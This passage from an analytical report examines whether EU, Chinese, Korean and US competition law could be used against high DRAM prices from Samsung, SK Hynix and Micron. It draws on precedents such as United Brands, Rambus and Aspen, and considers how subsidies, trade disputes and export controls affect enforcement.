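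EU law differs on paper because Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a dominant company to impose "unfair" prices. In *United Brands* (1978), a case about bananas, the Court of Justice suggested a two-part test. An authority first asks whether the gap between price and cost is excessive. If so, it asks whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products.

With Micron's gross margin at 87%, memory prices might meet the first part of the test, although a fair measure of cost would include research, the cost of capital and losses from bad years. The second part is harder to meet because CXMT charges about as much as the accused makers, so comparing their prices doesn't suggest unfairness. A comparison with past prices depends on the year chosen, since DDR4 was unusually cheap in late 2024. In a 2017 case about music royalties in Latvia, the court added that a price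 difference has to be significant and persistent, and a shortage that ends in 2028 might not count as persistent.

Before applying the test, an authority would also have to show dominance. EU courts usually presume it at a market share of 50%, and the Commission considers it unlikely below 40%. Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Commission could instead argue that the three makers are dominant together. It would have to show that each can see what the others are doing, that they can punish one that departs from their common conduct, and that customers and outside suppliers cannot undermine that conduct. The Commission would not have to prove an agreement, so in principle it could act against what American lawyers call conscious parallelism. CXMT's rapid growth would be a good defence because it suggests that an outside supplier can undermine the three makers'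 conduct.

After the 1973 oil crisis, the Commission tried a different argument that suits a shortage better. It decided that each oil company had temporarily become dominant over its regular customers, who could not find another supplier. It accused BP of abusing that position by cutting deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buyer, more than to others. The Court of Justice annulled the decision in 1978 because ABG had been only an occasional customer, and it left open whether a shortage can make an ordinary supplier dominant. A small PC maker that has bought from Samsung for years and suddenly gets nothing could make a better case than ABG did, though that case would concern supply, not price.

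Chinese and Korean authorities could open a case against the DRAM makers without first finding evidence of collusion, such as an incriminating email. Both countries presume that three companies are dominant if they have at least 75% of a market between them and none has less than 10%. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 88% of world DRAM revenue. Both laws prohibit dominant companies from abusing their position through prices. In 2015, China used its rule to fine Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, 6.1 billion yuan (about $975 million), partly for charging unfairly high patent royalties. The DRAM makers could challenge the presumption, and their combined share in China may be lower because CXMT sells most of its output there.

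Europe's closest precedent in memory is the Rambus case. In 2007 the European Commission accused Rambus of charging unreasonable royalties on DRAM patents. It alleged "intentional deceptive conduct", saying Rambus had hidden the patents while helping to design an industry standard, according to ABC News' *European Commission Accuses Rambus of 'Patent Ambush'*. Once manufacturers had adopted the standard, they could not avoid paying the royalties. In 2009 Rambus provisionally agreed to cap its fees for five years, and the Commission agreed to drop the case without a fine, according to Taipei Times (2009).

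The FTC brought a similar charge, described in Pinsent Masons' *Memory chip antitrust investigations in the US*, but an appeals court overturned its decision in 2008. Both authorities relied on the alleged deception to explain why the royalties were too high. In its decision, the European Commission also stressed the damage to confidence in standard-setting. Nobody has accused the DRAM makers of anything comparable.

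Authorities have had more success against high prices for old medicines. In 2021 the drug company Aspen promised the European Commission to cut the European prices of six cancer drugs by an average of 73%. The drugs had been off patent for 50 years, so Aspen could not argue that it needed the profits to recover development costs. Memory makers can argue that they need their profits to pay for new factories.

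### Industrial policy and export controls

Governments that enforce competition law also want chip factories. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department completed awards of up to $6.2 billion to Micron, $4.7 billion to Samsung and $458 million to SK Hynix for American plants. A successful prosecution could cost the companies more than these awards. Under US guidelines, the calculation of a fine starts from 20% of affected sales, so a cartel that affected $50 billion of sales would face a starting figure of $10 billion. Prosecutors can still bring a case, but other parts of the government would have reason to want a modest fine.

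South Korea gains from expensive memory because its companies sell most of their output abroad and pay tax at home. Punishing Samsung and SK Hynix would mainly benefit foreign buyers. The incentives are reversed in the interface-chip inquiry, where the suspects are foreign and lower prices would save Korean companies money. This incentive does not weaken the evidence, and American investigators had searched two of the suspects six months earlier.

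In 2018 China bought a great deal of DRAM and made almost none, so it had strong reason to press for lower prices. By 2026 CXMT, the company China relies on to replace foreign suppliers, was itself profiting from the shortage. Chinese phone makers would still like cheaper memory, but a campaign against high prices would also hurt CXMT.

Trade disputes make it harder to judge China's actions against Nvidia. SAMR announced its investigation a week after the United States tightened export controls in December 2024, and it announced its preliminary finding while the two governments were holding trade talks in Madrid. In November 2025 the White House said China would take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies. Competition authorities normally drop a case because the evidence is weak or the company has changed its behaviour, rather than as part of a trade deal.

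American policy works against competition in other ways. Export controls slow CXMT's growth. *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how a patent order could block memory imports while President Trump is pushing companies to produce in the United States. Trump also said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, which means the government collects more from those sales when Nvidia raises its prices.
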